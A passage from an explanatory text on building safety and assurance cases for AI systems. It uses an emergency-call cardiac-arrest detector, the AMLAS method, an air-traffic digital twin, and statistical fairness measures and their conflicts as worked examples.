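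Even a clear improvement at a later step in the chain may not improve the final outcome. The HeartRunner trial tested the effect of alerting trained volunteers near a cardiac arrest. More patients received CPR and defibrillation from bystanders, but survival after 30 days did not improve significantly (European Society of Cardiology, 2026).

The missing steps are easy to overlook when the software performs well. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) cites 93.1 and 90.5 per cent as validation of real-time support for dispatchers, although the difference could be due to chance. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that ChatCPR, a newer AI agent that gives CPR instructions, scored 100 per cent on checklists based on medical guidelines and outperformed human dispatchers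 on recordings of real calls. These results are comparable to those the Copenhagen researchers had before their trial. They support a claim about the quality of the instructions, but not about how a frightened caller acts on them.

### The branch from goal to solution

The top-level claim requires only that the software does not increase the risk to patients, so the author does not have to prove that it saves lives. For Copenhagen, the goal at the top of this branch could be "The alerts do not put patients at greater risk than they would face without the software". Its context would specify the software version, the dispatch protocol and that calls are in Danish. The strategy beneath it would be to argue separately over detection, false alerts, availability, dispatchers' response to alerts, and calls without an alert. Each part would have its own goal, and the solutions would come from the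 two studies.

| Goal | Solution | State of the support |
|---|---|---|
| While running, the software flags at least 80 per cent of confirmed arrests | Comparison with the registry, on recorded and live calls | Good for calls in Danish |
| It flags no more than 3 per cent of other calls | The same comparison | Good for calls in Danish |
| It processes at least 99 per cent of calls | Server records from the trial | False during the trial |
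| When an alert appears, recognition is at most 2 percentage points lower than without it | Results of the randomised trial | Fair, but nobody set the margin in advance |
| When no alert appears, dispatchers recognise arrests as often as they did before installation | None | Undeveloped |

The availability goal fails because the servers were too small. The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, and the software processed only 75 per cent of them. The downtime affected arrests and other calls equally, so the software would have flagged only about 64 per cent of all arrests (0.747 × 0.85). The claim of 85 per cent sensitivity holds only while the software is running, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about the whole service. The researchers extended the trial to make up for the lost calls, but an ambulance service would need larger servers and a test under full load.

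The last two goals concern human oversight, which involves more than being free to overrule the software. Dispatchers in the trial clearly had that freedom, but they failed to recognise 22 arrests in the intervention group even though an alert had appeared, so their judgement sometimes added new mistakes. There is good support for claiming that dispatchers can dismiss an alert, but it is much harder to support a claim that they dismiss the right ones.

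The trial also provides no evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers randomised only calls that the software had flagged. The recordings suggest that over-reliance poses little danger while the software is running. Dispatchers recognised only 10 of the 146 cardiac arrests that the software missed in 2014, so relying on it completely would have made them miss those 10, about 1 per cent of all arrests. Over-reliance is more dangerous when the software is down, because dispatchers could miss arrests that they would normally recognise. During the trial, a screen without an alert could mean that the software had found nothing, that the researchers had hidden the alert, or that the server was down. The safety case should therefore include a goal that dispatchers can always see whether the software is working.

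### Defeaters for the branch

If the Welsh ambulance service reused this branch, the change of language would challenge the first two goals. As in the earlier example of a new dialect, the defeater belongs on the arrows between the test results and the claims. The wider literature gives little reason to assume that the results would transfer. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. In 11 of these, researchers developed a model and tested it on past data, but none validated it on independent data, such as calls from another service. Silva, Pretto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, found that models for cardiac arrest care often perform slightly worse on data from outside their training population. The developer could answer this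 defeater only by testing on calls from Wales, and would also have to check performance separately for each group of callers.

Changes in practice could weaken the evidence for the goal about dispatchers' response to alerts. Dispatchers in the region around Copenhagen can call on volunteers to help at a cardiac arrest, but Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that they did so in only 57 per cent of eligible cases. The service has since changed its procedures so that dispatchers call on volunteers more consistently. A change like this could alter how dispatchers handle suspected arrests in general, so evidence from 2018 and 2019 may no longer describe their work. The safety case needs a plan to check for such changes after deployment.

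Accurate software may not bring any benefit if people ignore its alerts. Suppose a safety case includes the goal "Dispatchers recognise more arrests with the software" and supports it only with the claim that the software detects more arrests than they do. The trial is evidence against that inference, but not against the accuracy claim. The researchers thought that more training for dispatchers and fewer false alerts might help. Either change would be a reason to run another trial before claiming that dispatchers recognise more arrests with the software. According to Lee, Kim and Chang, the two randomised trials in their review showed no consistent improvement in dispatch.

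### AMLAS, a method for the machine-learning component

The goals about detection and false alerts need a detailed argument as well as a test result, because readers will ask why the developer chose that data, threshold and model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York. Each stage has a GSN argument pattern that the developer completes while building the model. The main example is a component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

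Stage 1 defines what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, without assuming any particular technology. The car must detect a stop sign early enough to brake, and it normally has several video frames in which to detect it. The engineers therefore require the component to detect the sign correctly in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. They also limit false detections to less than 1 per cent of frames, because braking for no reason may cause a collision.

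Stage 2 translates these into requirements that developers can test on a model. Performance requirements set a threshold on a measure. Robustness requirements list the conditions under which the model must still meet that threshold, such as rain, fog, glare and partly hidden signs. The example uses a single performance score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors in position. Since a good combined score could hide a poor result on one of these, the developer has to show that a model with the required score also satisfies each original requirement. For the emergency-call system, it would be clearer to keep sensitivity and specificity separate and list conditions such as bad telephone lines, background noise and callers who are not beside the patient.

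Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. The stop-sign images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. Relevance would be a much larger problem if Danish emergency calls were used in Wales. The developers also divide the data into three sets, one each for building the model, running their own tests, and verification. People independent of the developers must collect and manage the verification data.

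In stage 4, the developers train the model and log the reasons for their decisions. Several candidate models may meet every requirement but balance missed signs against false detections differently, so the developers have to explain their choice in the log. They would record a decision like Corti's to tolerate more false alerts in order to miss fewer cardiac arrests.

In stage 5, independent testers try to make the model fail by using many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign on a dark, foggy road. They can also add artificial fog until performance drops below the requirement, and then argue that real fog on the car's routes will not be that thick. In some cases they can prove mathematically that small changes to an image won't alter the output, but this takes too much computing power for many of the large networks that industry uses. For the emergency-call system, good test cases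 would include patients who gasp and callers who can't reach the patient. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers were less likely to recognise an arrest when the caller was not at the patient's side.

In stage 6, the developers install the model in the real system and check that it still meets the requirements. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the model, so they repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also record their assumptions about hardware and operating conditions and plan how to detect when those assumptions no longer hold. Such checks might have exposed Copenhagen's undersized servers before the trial began.

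AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so an author must combine it with a safety case for the whole service. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, like the emergency-call system, and not for large language models. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how to define precise measures for safety requirements. The method also can't guarantee that the engineers started with the right hazards. When hospitals began using a prostate cancer system that had been through AMLAS, its developers discovered that the model could classify a sample correctly as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard they had not foreseen.

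### A simulated airspace with physical measures

In one example from aviation, much of the evidence has physical units. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the air traffic control company NATS, has built a digital twin of part of UK airspace. The twin is a computer model that researchers can update with data from the real airspace, and they use it to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case with the top-level claim that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy means how closely the model matches recorded data, and fidelity means how realistically it represents the airspace.

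The case has four strategies, each building on the one before. They cover the data from radar and other sources, the virtual airspace built from that data, the software that predicts aircraft movements, and the AI agents' use of the twin. This arrangement helps the researchers locate errors. They can replay a recorded flight in the virtual airspace and compare it with the original data, then compare a predicted flight with the replay. If only the prediction is wrong, the error did not come from the data or the virtual airspace.

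Researchers can measure a prediction error as a distance along the aircraft's path, a distance to the side and a difference in height. These distances matter because controllers must normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Keane and colleagues measure the errors every six seconds, when a new radar position arrives, and over the interval from one instruction to the next. At a minimum, the average errors must be smaller than those of BADA, the industry's standard model, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also plan separate claims for each aircraft type and manoeuvre, so that good results for cruising aircraft don't hide poor ones for descents.

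Even here, not every measure has a threshold. Real flights vary because pilots react at different speeds and aircraft carry different weights, so the twin also generates a range of possible flights. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the researchers compared the distributions of simulated and real descent times. One measure of how far the simulated times would have to shift to match the real ones came to 31.8 seconds. BADA predicts only a single descent, so it can't provide a baseline. Keane and colleagues set no fixed threshold and begin by asking whether the distributions look similar and whether the model is improving. This is reasonable during development, but a model can improve steadily and still not be good enough.

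Keane and colleagues describe their case as a map of the evidence they need, and do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. They make no claim about safety because the twin is only a training and testing environment. They also assume they can assure the twin separately from the AI agents that use it, though they acknowledge that the two could behave unexpectedly together. The Copenhagen trial is a reason to test that assumption, because accurate software and trained dispatchers together achieved less than the software's accuracy had suggested.

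## Supporting a claim of fairness

A medical registry can show whether the emergency-call system detected a cardiac arrest, but no registry shows whether the service treated a caller fairly. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, most of which compare a system's results for different groups of people. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, found some guidance on matching a measure to a system's use but no widely accepted method. Whoever writes a safety case therefore has to defend the choice of measure as well as the result.

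### Four common measures

Four quantities are enough to define the most common measures. The base rate is the share of a group's calls that concern a cardiac arrest. The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of those arrests that the software flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other calls that it flags, and the positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct.

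| Measure | What must be the same in every group | In the emergency-call system |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people whom the system flags | The software raises alerts on the same share of English and Welsh calls |
| Equal opportunity | The true-positive rate | It detects the same share of arrests in each language |
| Equalised odds | The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate | It also raises false alerts on the same share of other calls in each language |
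| Equal predictive value | The positive predictive value | An alert is as likely to be right in one language as in the other |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains that both criteria avoid a defect of demographic parity, which even a perfect predictor fails when base rates differ. Suppose one district has an older population and twice as many cardiac arrests per call as another. Software that flagged every arrest and nothing else would raise alerts twice as often in the first district. To achieve demographic parity, the developer would have to make the software miss arrests in the first district or raise false alerts in the second. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity better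 suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions.

Equal opportunity is a natural starting point for the emergency-call system because a missed cardiac arrest is the most dangerous error, but it doesn't account for false alerts. If the software raised false alerts on 3 per cent of English calls and 15 per cent of Welsh calls, dispatchers might learn to dismiss alerts on Welsh calls. Welsh callers could then receive worse care even if the software detected arrests equally well in both languages.

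### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both statements were correct because ProPublica had compared false-positive rates, while Northpointe had compared predictive values.

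Chouldechova showed that this was no coincidence. Suppose a group has N people and a share p of them have the condition that the system looks for. The number of correct flags is then:

TPR × p × N

For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of positive predictive value. The number of wrong flags is therefore:

TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who don't have the condition gives the false-positive rate:

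FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true-positive rate, only the first factor can differ between them. So if the system produces any false positives, the groups can have the same false-positive rate only if they have the same base rate. The following example has 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
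| People with the condition | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags, at a true-positive rate of 0.75 | 150 | 75 |
| Wrong flags, at a predictive value of 0.6 | 100 | 50 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Share of the group flagged | 25% | 12.5% |

This system satisfies equal opportunity and equal predictive value but fails equalised odds and demographic parity. The developer could satisfy equalised odds by raising the false-positive rate in group B to 12.5 per cent, but then only 40 per cent of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 60 per cent in group A.

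In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the predictive values and true-positive rates were the same for both groups, the false-positive rate given by the formula would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The conflict also affects the emergency-call system. In the earlier calculation, halving the base rate without changing the software's error rates reduced the share of alerts that were correct from 21 to about 12 per cent. If Welsh speakers reported arrests half as often as English speakers, software that satisfied equalised odds would fail equal predictive value.

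Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three fairness requirements. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that among people with a score of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent in each group have the condition being predicted. The second is that people who have the condition receive the same average score in each group, and the third is the same for people who don't have it. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

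The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judgement. An ambulance service would still face the conflict if it switched off the software and relied on dispatchers.

### Replies to the impossibility results

People accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether fairness requires a system to satisfy every measure. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) cites several philosophy papers on this question, including one that argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. In another, *On statistical criteria of algorithmic fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the usual criteria that a fair system might have to meet.

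In a simplified version of the coin game from Hedden's argument, everyone in two rooms has a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads. In the first room, half the coins have a 90 per cent chance and half a 10 per cent chance. In the second, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. A predictor reads each mark, ignores the room, and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and this seems to treat nobody unfairly. Yet the true-positive rate is 90 per cent in the first room and 60 per cent in the second, and the false-positive rates are 10 and 40 per cent. The predictive values also differ, even though half the coins in each room land heads on average.

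The example shows that a gap between groups doesn't by itself prove unfairness. It helps the developer of the emergency-call system less, because the mark on a coin contains everything anyone could know about the next toss. The software may detect fewer arrests in Welsh calls only because the developer had few Welsh recordings, and more recordings might close the gap. To use Hedden's argument, an author would first have to rule out fixable causes.

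Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute had different ideas of what fairness is. Equal predictive values give a score the same meaning for every defendant, while equal error rates mean that each group suffers comparable mistakes. Choosing between them is a value judgment, and Jacobs and Wallach object that presenting it as mathematics hides it from the people it affects most.

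The consequences of a flag can help with this decision. Chouldechova analyses the harm from high-risk scores that lead to harsher penalties, but notes that some risk scores bring help instead. An alert on an emergency call brings help to the patient, and much of the burden of a false alert falls on the dispatcher and other callers. Unequal false-positive rates are therefore less unjust to the group with the higher rate than they are in sentencing. The Welsh service could defensibly make equal opportunity its main measure and report false alerts in each language beside it. Before anyone sees the test results, the author should ask Welsh speakers whether they accept the reason for this choice, then attach it to the goal as a justification.

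### When a group is too small to measure

Even a well-chosen measure needs enough data from each group. Suppose the developer collects recorded calls in a minority language, 30 of which concern a cardiac arrest, and the software detects 24. The detection rate is 80 per cent, but with so few arrests the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, uses this formula:

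[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.8, n = 30 and z = 1.96, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. The software could therefore be performing better than it did on the Danish recordings from 2014, or it could be missing more than a third of arrests.

The difference in performance between the two groups is also uncertain. The software detected 84.1 per cent of the 918 cardiac arrests in the Danish recordings, about 4 percentage points more than in the minority-language calls. A 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 points in favour of the minority-language callers to 19 points against them. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, but that would barely support a claim that the software works equally well for both groups.

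A better approach is to state the largest acceptable gap in advance, such as 5 points, and accept the claim only if the whole interval lies within it. This needs far more data. Just estimating the minority-language rate to within 5 points either way would take about 250 arrests. If speakers of that language reported 2 per cent of the arrests at a centre with 900 a year, collecting 250 would take almost 14 years. The developer could pool calls from several services or ask actors to simulate them, but would then have to argue that those calls resemble the centre's own.

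Dividing callers more finely, for example by age as well as language, makes each group smaller and increases the number of comparisons. A developer who tests 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about one apparent gap by chance, even if the software treats all of them alike.

### Construct validity: whether the measure captures fairness

If a fairness measure captures the wrong thing, collecting more data won't correct it. Fairness is what social scientists call a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and researchers have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach point out that every such inference rests on assumptions, and argue that many of the harms described in the literature on unfair software come from untested assumptions.

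One of their examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care as a proxy. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. In one such system, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. Even if the software had predicted costs accurately for everyone, it could still have directed help away from people who needed it.

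Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the property hasn't changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. They then divide construct validity into seven aspects. The following table applies these aspects to the difference in detection rates between English and Welsh calls, used here to measure whether the software treats Welsh speakers fairly.

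| Aspect | Question | Application to the emergency-call system |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Much better detection in Welsh, despite few training recordings, would suggest a mistake in the test |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant? | It leaves out callers who felt they had to switch to English |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same property? | The time taken to detect an arrest might show a similar gap |
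| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Poor rural telephone lines could cause the gap |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Patients in the group with lower detection should receive chest compressions later |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe? | The gap should shrink as the developer adds Welsh recordings |
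| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on it? | A developer could close the gap by making detection in English worse |

Construct validity is a matter of degree, so no single test can settle it. The author could make it a separate goal in a GSN diagram, such as "The gap in detection rates is a good enough indicator of unfair treatment for this decision". Evidence about line quality or recognition times would then support or challenge that goal. Jacobs and Wallach accept that a single measure is unlikely to capture a property as contested as fairness, but they expect anyone who uses one to state which understanding of fairness it represents. A context element is a good place to state that understanding.

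The way callers are assigned to groups needs the same scrutiny. Jacobs and Wallach prefer people to describe their own race or gender, because guessing it from other data causes errors and can itself do harm. A dispatcher can't ask a frightened caller for this information, and a researcher who guessed callers' ethnicity from their voices would be measuring accents. The language of a call is easier to establish, but comparing calls by language wouldn't show whether the software works worse for an ethnic minority whose members call in English. If the developer had a language model label the calls, someone would have to check those labels as well. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws on Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models that judge other systems' output.

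### The case for measures and the case against

Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that, despite these problems, fairness measures let developers quantify the effect of a change, which can strongly support a claim. Outsiders can also use them to challenge a company, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Without a comparison between groups, a good overall result can hide a bad one for a minority. If 2 per cent of cardiac arrests came from minority-language calls and the software missed every one of them, its overall detection rate would fall by less than 2 percentage points.

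Repeating a calculation also takes less effort than convening a panel. In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed methods for evaluating trustworthy AI and found that fairness was one of the few areas with fully automated methods. A service could run such a check after every software update.

Developers can satisfy a fairness measure without making a system fairer. Kaas and colleagues describe a hiring system trained on biased data, whose developers require it to select one woman for every man. The numbers improve, but the model's judgement of each applicant remains biased. Kaas and colleagues also object that most fairness research considers only the person a system makes a prediction about. In an emergency call this is the patient, but an unfair burden could also fall on dispatchers.

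McCormack and Bendechache found that researchers used inconsistent criteria even for similar methods in similar industries, and that people still had to decide what was fair for each use. Specialists and the public did not always agree on this. In one attempt to reduce age bias in job selection, two well-known fairness toolkits needed so much human effort that the researchers considered them impractical for real use.

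Jacobs and Wallach worry that a good score will lead people to call a system fair and stop examining it. This is a reason to claim only what the measure shows. A large gap in detection rates is strong evidence of a problem that needs an explanation, but a small gap supports only the claim that the rates are similar. The safety case needs other arguments for the rest of what people mean by fairness.

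### Argument patterns for fairness

The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* contains an argument pattern that can include those other arguments. The institute developed the pattern for digital mental health technology, with users and other stakeholders, as part of its work on Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. The top-level goal mainly concerns the equal sharing of harms and benefits, but also covers broader questions of social justice. In addition to the usual context elements for the system and its use, the pattern has one that identifies the stakeholders. Four arguments support the goal, shown here with possible goals for the emergency-call system.

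| Argument | What the author argues | Possible goal for the emergency-call system |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | The team has looked for biases and dealt with them openly enough for stakeholders to judge the work | The team has corrected the biases it found in the recordings and the arrest registry |
| Non-exclusion | The system does not shut people out or leave them with an inferior service | Callers whose language the software can't process get the same questions from dispatchers as before |
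| Non-discrimination | The system does not discriminate against protected groups or others at a disadvantage | Detection in Welsh is at most 5 points lower than in English |
| Equitable impact | People benefit, with priority for those in most need, and the benefit lasts | Recognition improves most for the groups whose arrests dispatchers used to miss most often |

Group measures belong mainly in the non-discrimination argument, and the pattern requires the team to explain its choice of measure. The first three arguments are mostly about avoiding harm, while the fourth is about doing good and is harder to support. Supporting it for the emergency-call system would require a trial comparing recognition with and without alerts in each group, and the Copenhagen trial was too small to settle whether alerts improve recognition even for all callers together.

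The institute warns against using the pattern as a checklist and expects stakeholders to help complete it. This is sensible, but it means two teams could complete the same pattern with very different standards of fairness.

Kaas and colleagues make fairness claims about every stage of a system's life, from planning to retirement. Their example is software that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often. A fairness argument should cover such choices, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have incomplete records and be excluded before anyone calculates a group fairness measure. Kaas and colleagues also want evidence that an appropriately diverse team planned the project, since patients and clinicians might question the developers' choice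 of problem.

In *Argument-based assurance cases*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example of a claim about the data itself, which is that neither the outcome a system predicts nor any proxy for it reflects structural bias. The regulator asks for an argument about how the development process kept such bias out, and for documents that record this work. In the health-care example, a team could have recorded every step carefully and still chosen cost as its proxy. Researchers discovered the problem by comparing patients' predicted costs with their actual health, and an author could look for a similar independent check. For the emergency-call system, doctors might review a sample of calls in each language to see whether the registry misses more arrests in one of them.

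There is little evidence about whether fairness cases make systems fairer. Hauer, Müller-Kress and colleagues (2023), in *Using Assurance Cases to assure the fulfillment…*, built one with a company whose software assigns doctors to hospital training posts. They judged it a great help to the company, especially for planning changes and preparing for regulation. This is encouraging, but it is their own view of a single project, and it concerns how useful the method was rather than how the software treated the doctors.

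### The FinBERT example

A fairness case can contain accurate group measures and still leave its main question unanswered. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025), in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, developed a case for software that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use such classifications, so repeated errors about one region could steer money away from it. The goal was fair treatment of news from the Global South and the Global North, and one supporting claim was that the software's output is fair and accurate across regions.

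Sabuncuoglu and colleagues tested FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, on a set of Indian news items split equally between positive, negative and neutral. Its accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.88 in its developers' original evaluation. Random guessing would have scored about 0.33. The researchers found no significant difference between groups in demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity, but they did not report the values or specify which groups they had compared.

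These results are compatible because a group measure compares groups within the test data, and a model that does badly on Indian news in general may do equally badly on every group within that news. The most important comparison for the goal is between regions, where the accuracy figures suggest a large gap. Some of that gap may come from differences in how difficult the two sets of news are or how people labelled them. A fairer test would use similar stories from both regions, labelled by the same people. Until someone runs that test, the accuracy result is a defeater for the claim about regions, and the group measures don't remove it.

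The researchers also examined a single error. FinBERT classified a report that new car registrations had fallen by 97 per cent as positive, with complete confidence. The classification stayed the same when they replaced "Europe" in the text with other regions, such as Asia and Africa, but changed to negative when they removed a sentence that contained a large sales figure. They concluded that the problem was reliability rather than fairness, and recorded it for other teams to consider. In a safety case, it would belong in the branch on accuracy.

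### What makers of medical devices disclose

Public evidence about fairness is scarce even where a regulator examines the product. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes for medical devices that use AI. They collected 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence on trustworthiness. They found evidence about fairness in 130 of the remaining 519, which is 25 per cent of those and about 12 per cent of all the summaries collected.

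The standard for evidence was low. A summary met it by reporting results for subgroups, steps to reduce bias, or an evaluation of differences between populations. Most that met it gave subgroup results, and few used an explicit fairness measure. The share of summaries with some evidence rose from 12.8 per cent in 2021 to 33.5 per cent in 2025, so disclosure is improving.

Salih and colleagues stress that they saw only public summaries. A manufacturer may have given the FDA a fuller analysis in confidence, and a missing result doesn't show that a device is unfair. But a hospital or ambulance service that wants to cite the regulator's approval as a solution in its own safety case usually can't tell from the summary whether anyone compared groups. It would have to ask the manufacturer, and the data might not exist. An earlier review of 692 devices, which Salih and colleagues cite, found that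 only 3.6 per cent of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the validation data.

### Standards on bias

An official standard could spare authors some of these decisions by setting a measure and a threshold. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent and reduce it. As with accuracy, the Act leaves the details to standards. None of the standards and drafts described here is known to set a general threshold for fairness.

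| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical report, adopted in Europe in December 2023 | Ways to measure and assess bias |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Technical specification of 2024, also adopted in Europe | Ways to treat unwanted bias in systems that classify or predict |
| prEN 18283 | European draft, dated November 2026 | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias |
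| prEN 18228 | European draft, dated June 2026 | Risk management for AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 26312 | Proposed project, out for a vote in February 2026 | Bias in AI that health-care organisations buy and use |

The first two documents come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), the European edition of the technical report, describes measurement techniques that an author could cite when defining a measure. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes its techniques as "agnostic of context", so it is unlikely to contain a threshold for emergency calls. But it puts acceptance criteria in the first stage of a project, before design begins, which fits the advice to choose a threshold before testing.

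In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out that a technical specification is not a full standard, and that the existing documents avoid directly answering the contested question of what bias is. They doubt that standards bodies can easily answer it, because a rule general enough for every AI system may be too vague to help, while a precise one may not suit the variety of systems and social values. They also ask whether bodies made up mainly of technical experts have the legitimacy to settle a question that legislators left open.

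The European draft prEN 18283 is the most relevant to an author who needs an agreed measure. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), experts reviewed it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and were still adjusting it the following month. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, lists a draft dated November 2026. The summary mentions measures and requirements but no thresholds. It defines the bias in question as bias that the system's provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification. The organisations that build and use a system would therefore still have considerable influence over which differences count as bias.

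The companion draft on risk management more explicitly leaves the threshold to the provider. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. For the emergency-call system, Corti could follow both drafts and still have to agree with the Welsh ambulance service on how large a gap in detection rates is tolerable. The proposed health-care specification would concern the ambulance service more directly, since it covers how organisations identify and address bias when they buy, install and monitor AI.

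## Supporting a claim about societal and environmental well-being

A developer who claims that the emergency-call system is fair has to choose among many competing measures, and readers can dispute that choice. Very few measures exist for a claim that the system is good for society, and most of the established ones concern electricity, so a goal about society may have no measure for readers to dispute.

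### How few measures exist

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *Measuring What Matters*. They started from eleven ethical principles that an earlier review had found in AI guidelines. They searched two large libraries of computing research for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, then added others from citations and experts' suggestions. At least two researchers screened each paper. The 257 papers they kept contained 791 measures. For each measure, the team recorded the principle, the part of the system it applied to, and the kind of harm it might reveal.

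| Principle | Measures | Share of the 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| Autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility together | 79 | About 10% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because 23 measures belong to more than one principle. Only 17 measures concern sustainability, and 15 of those, such as total energy consumption, apply to the whole system.

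Rismani and colleagues also sorted the measures by type of harm, and 205 of them fell under harm to society at large. All 205 concern either how well people can understand a system or what resources it uses, and none covers cultural, socio-economic or political harm. Only 213 of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced.

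The count comes from a search of computing libraries, which would miss many of the measures that economists or sociologists use, and the researchers acknowledge that others may exist only in preprints. Classifying the measures also involved judgement. Two people independently coded the first 100, but the lead author handled most of the rest. The collection closed in February 2024, before most of the research on chatbots and well-being was published. The percentages therefore describe what computer scientists had published by then, and developers are likely to look in that literature first.

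Other reviews found a similar gap. McCormack and Bendechache knew of no metrics for societal and environmental well-being, although the energy measures in the larger count suggest that some existed. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* for the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards. They include benefit to people and the environment among their principles for AI, but discuss metrics only for explainability, privacy and fairness.

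### The parts of the requirement

"Societal and environmental well-being" is too broad to be a single goal. The division below draws mostly on the EU checklist's questions about energy, jobs, society and democracy, but an author should also include the well-being of the people who use the system.

| Part | What people can measure | Who has the data | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and emissions | Electricity used, and the emissions from generating it | The developer and whoever runs the servers | Days or weeks |
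| Work and skills | Jobs, hours, pay, and performance without the software | Employers and statistics offices | Months or years |
| Users' well-being | Loneliness, mood and social contact, usually from questionnaires | Researchers, and developers for records of use | Weeks to a year in the studies so far |
| Institutions and democracy | Public trust, voter turnout, changes of opinion | Survey organisations, election authorities and researchers | Minutes for an opinion, years for an institution |

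### Energy and emissions

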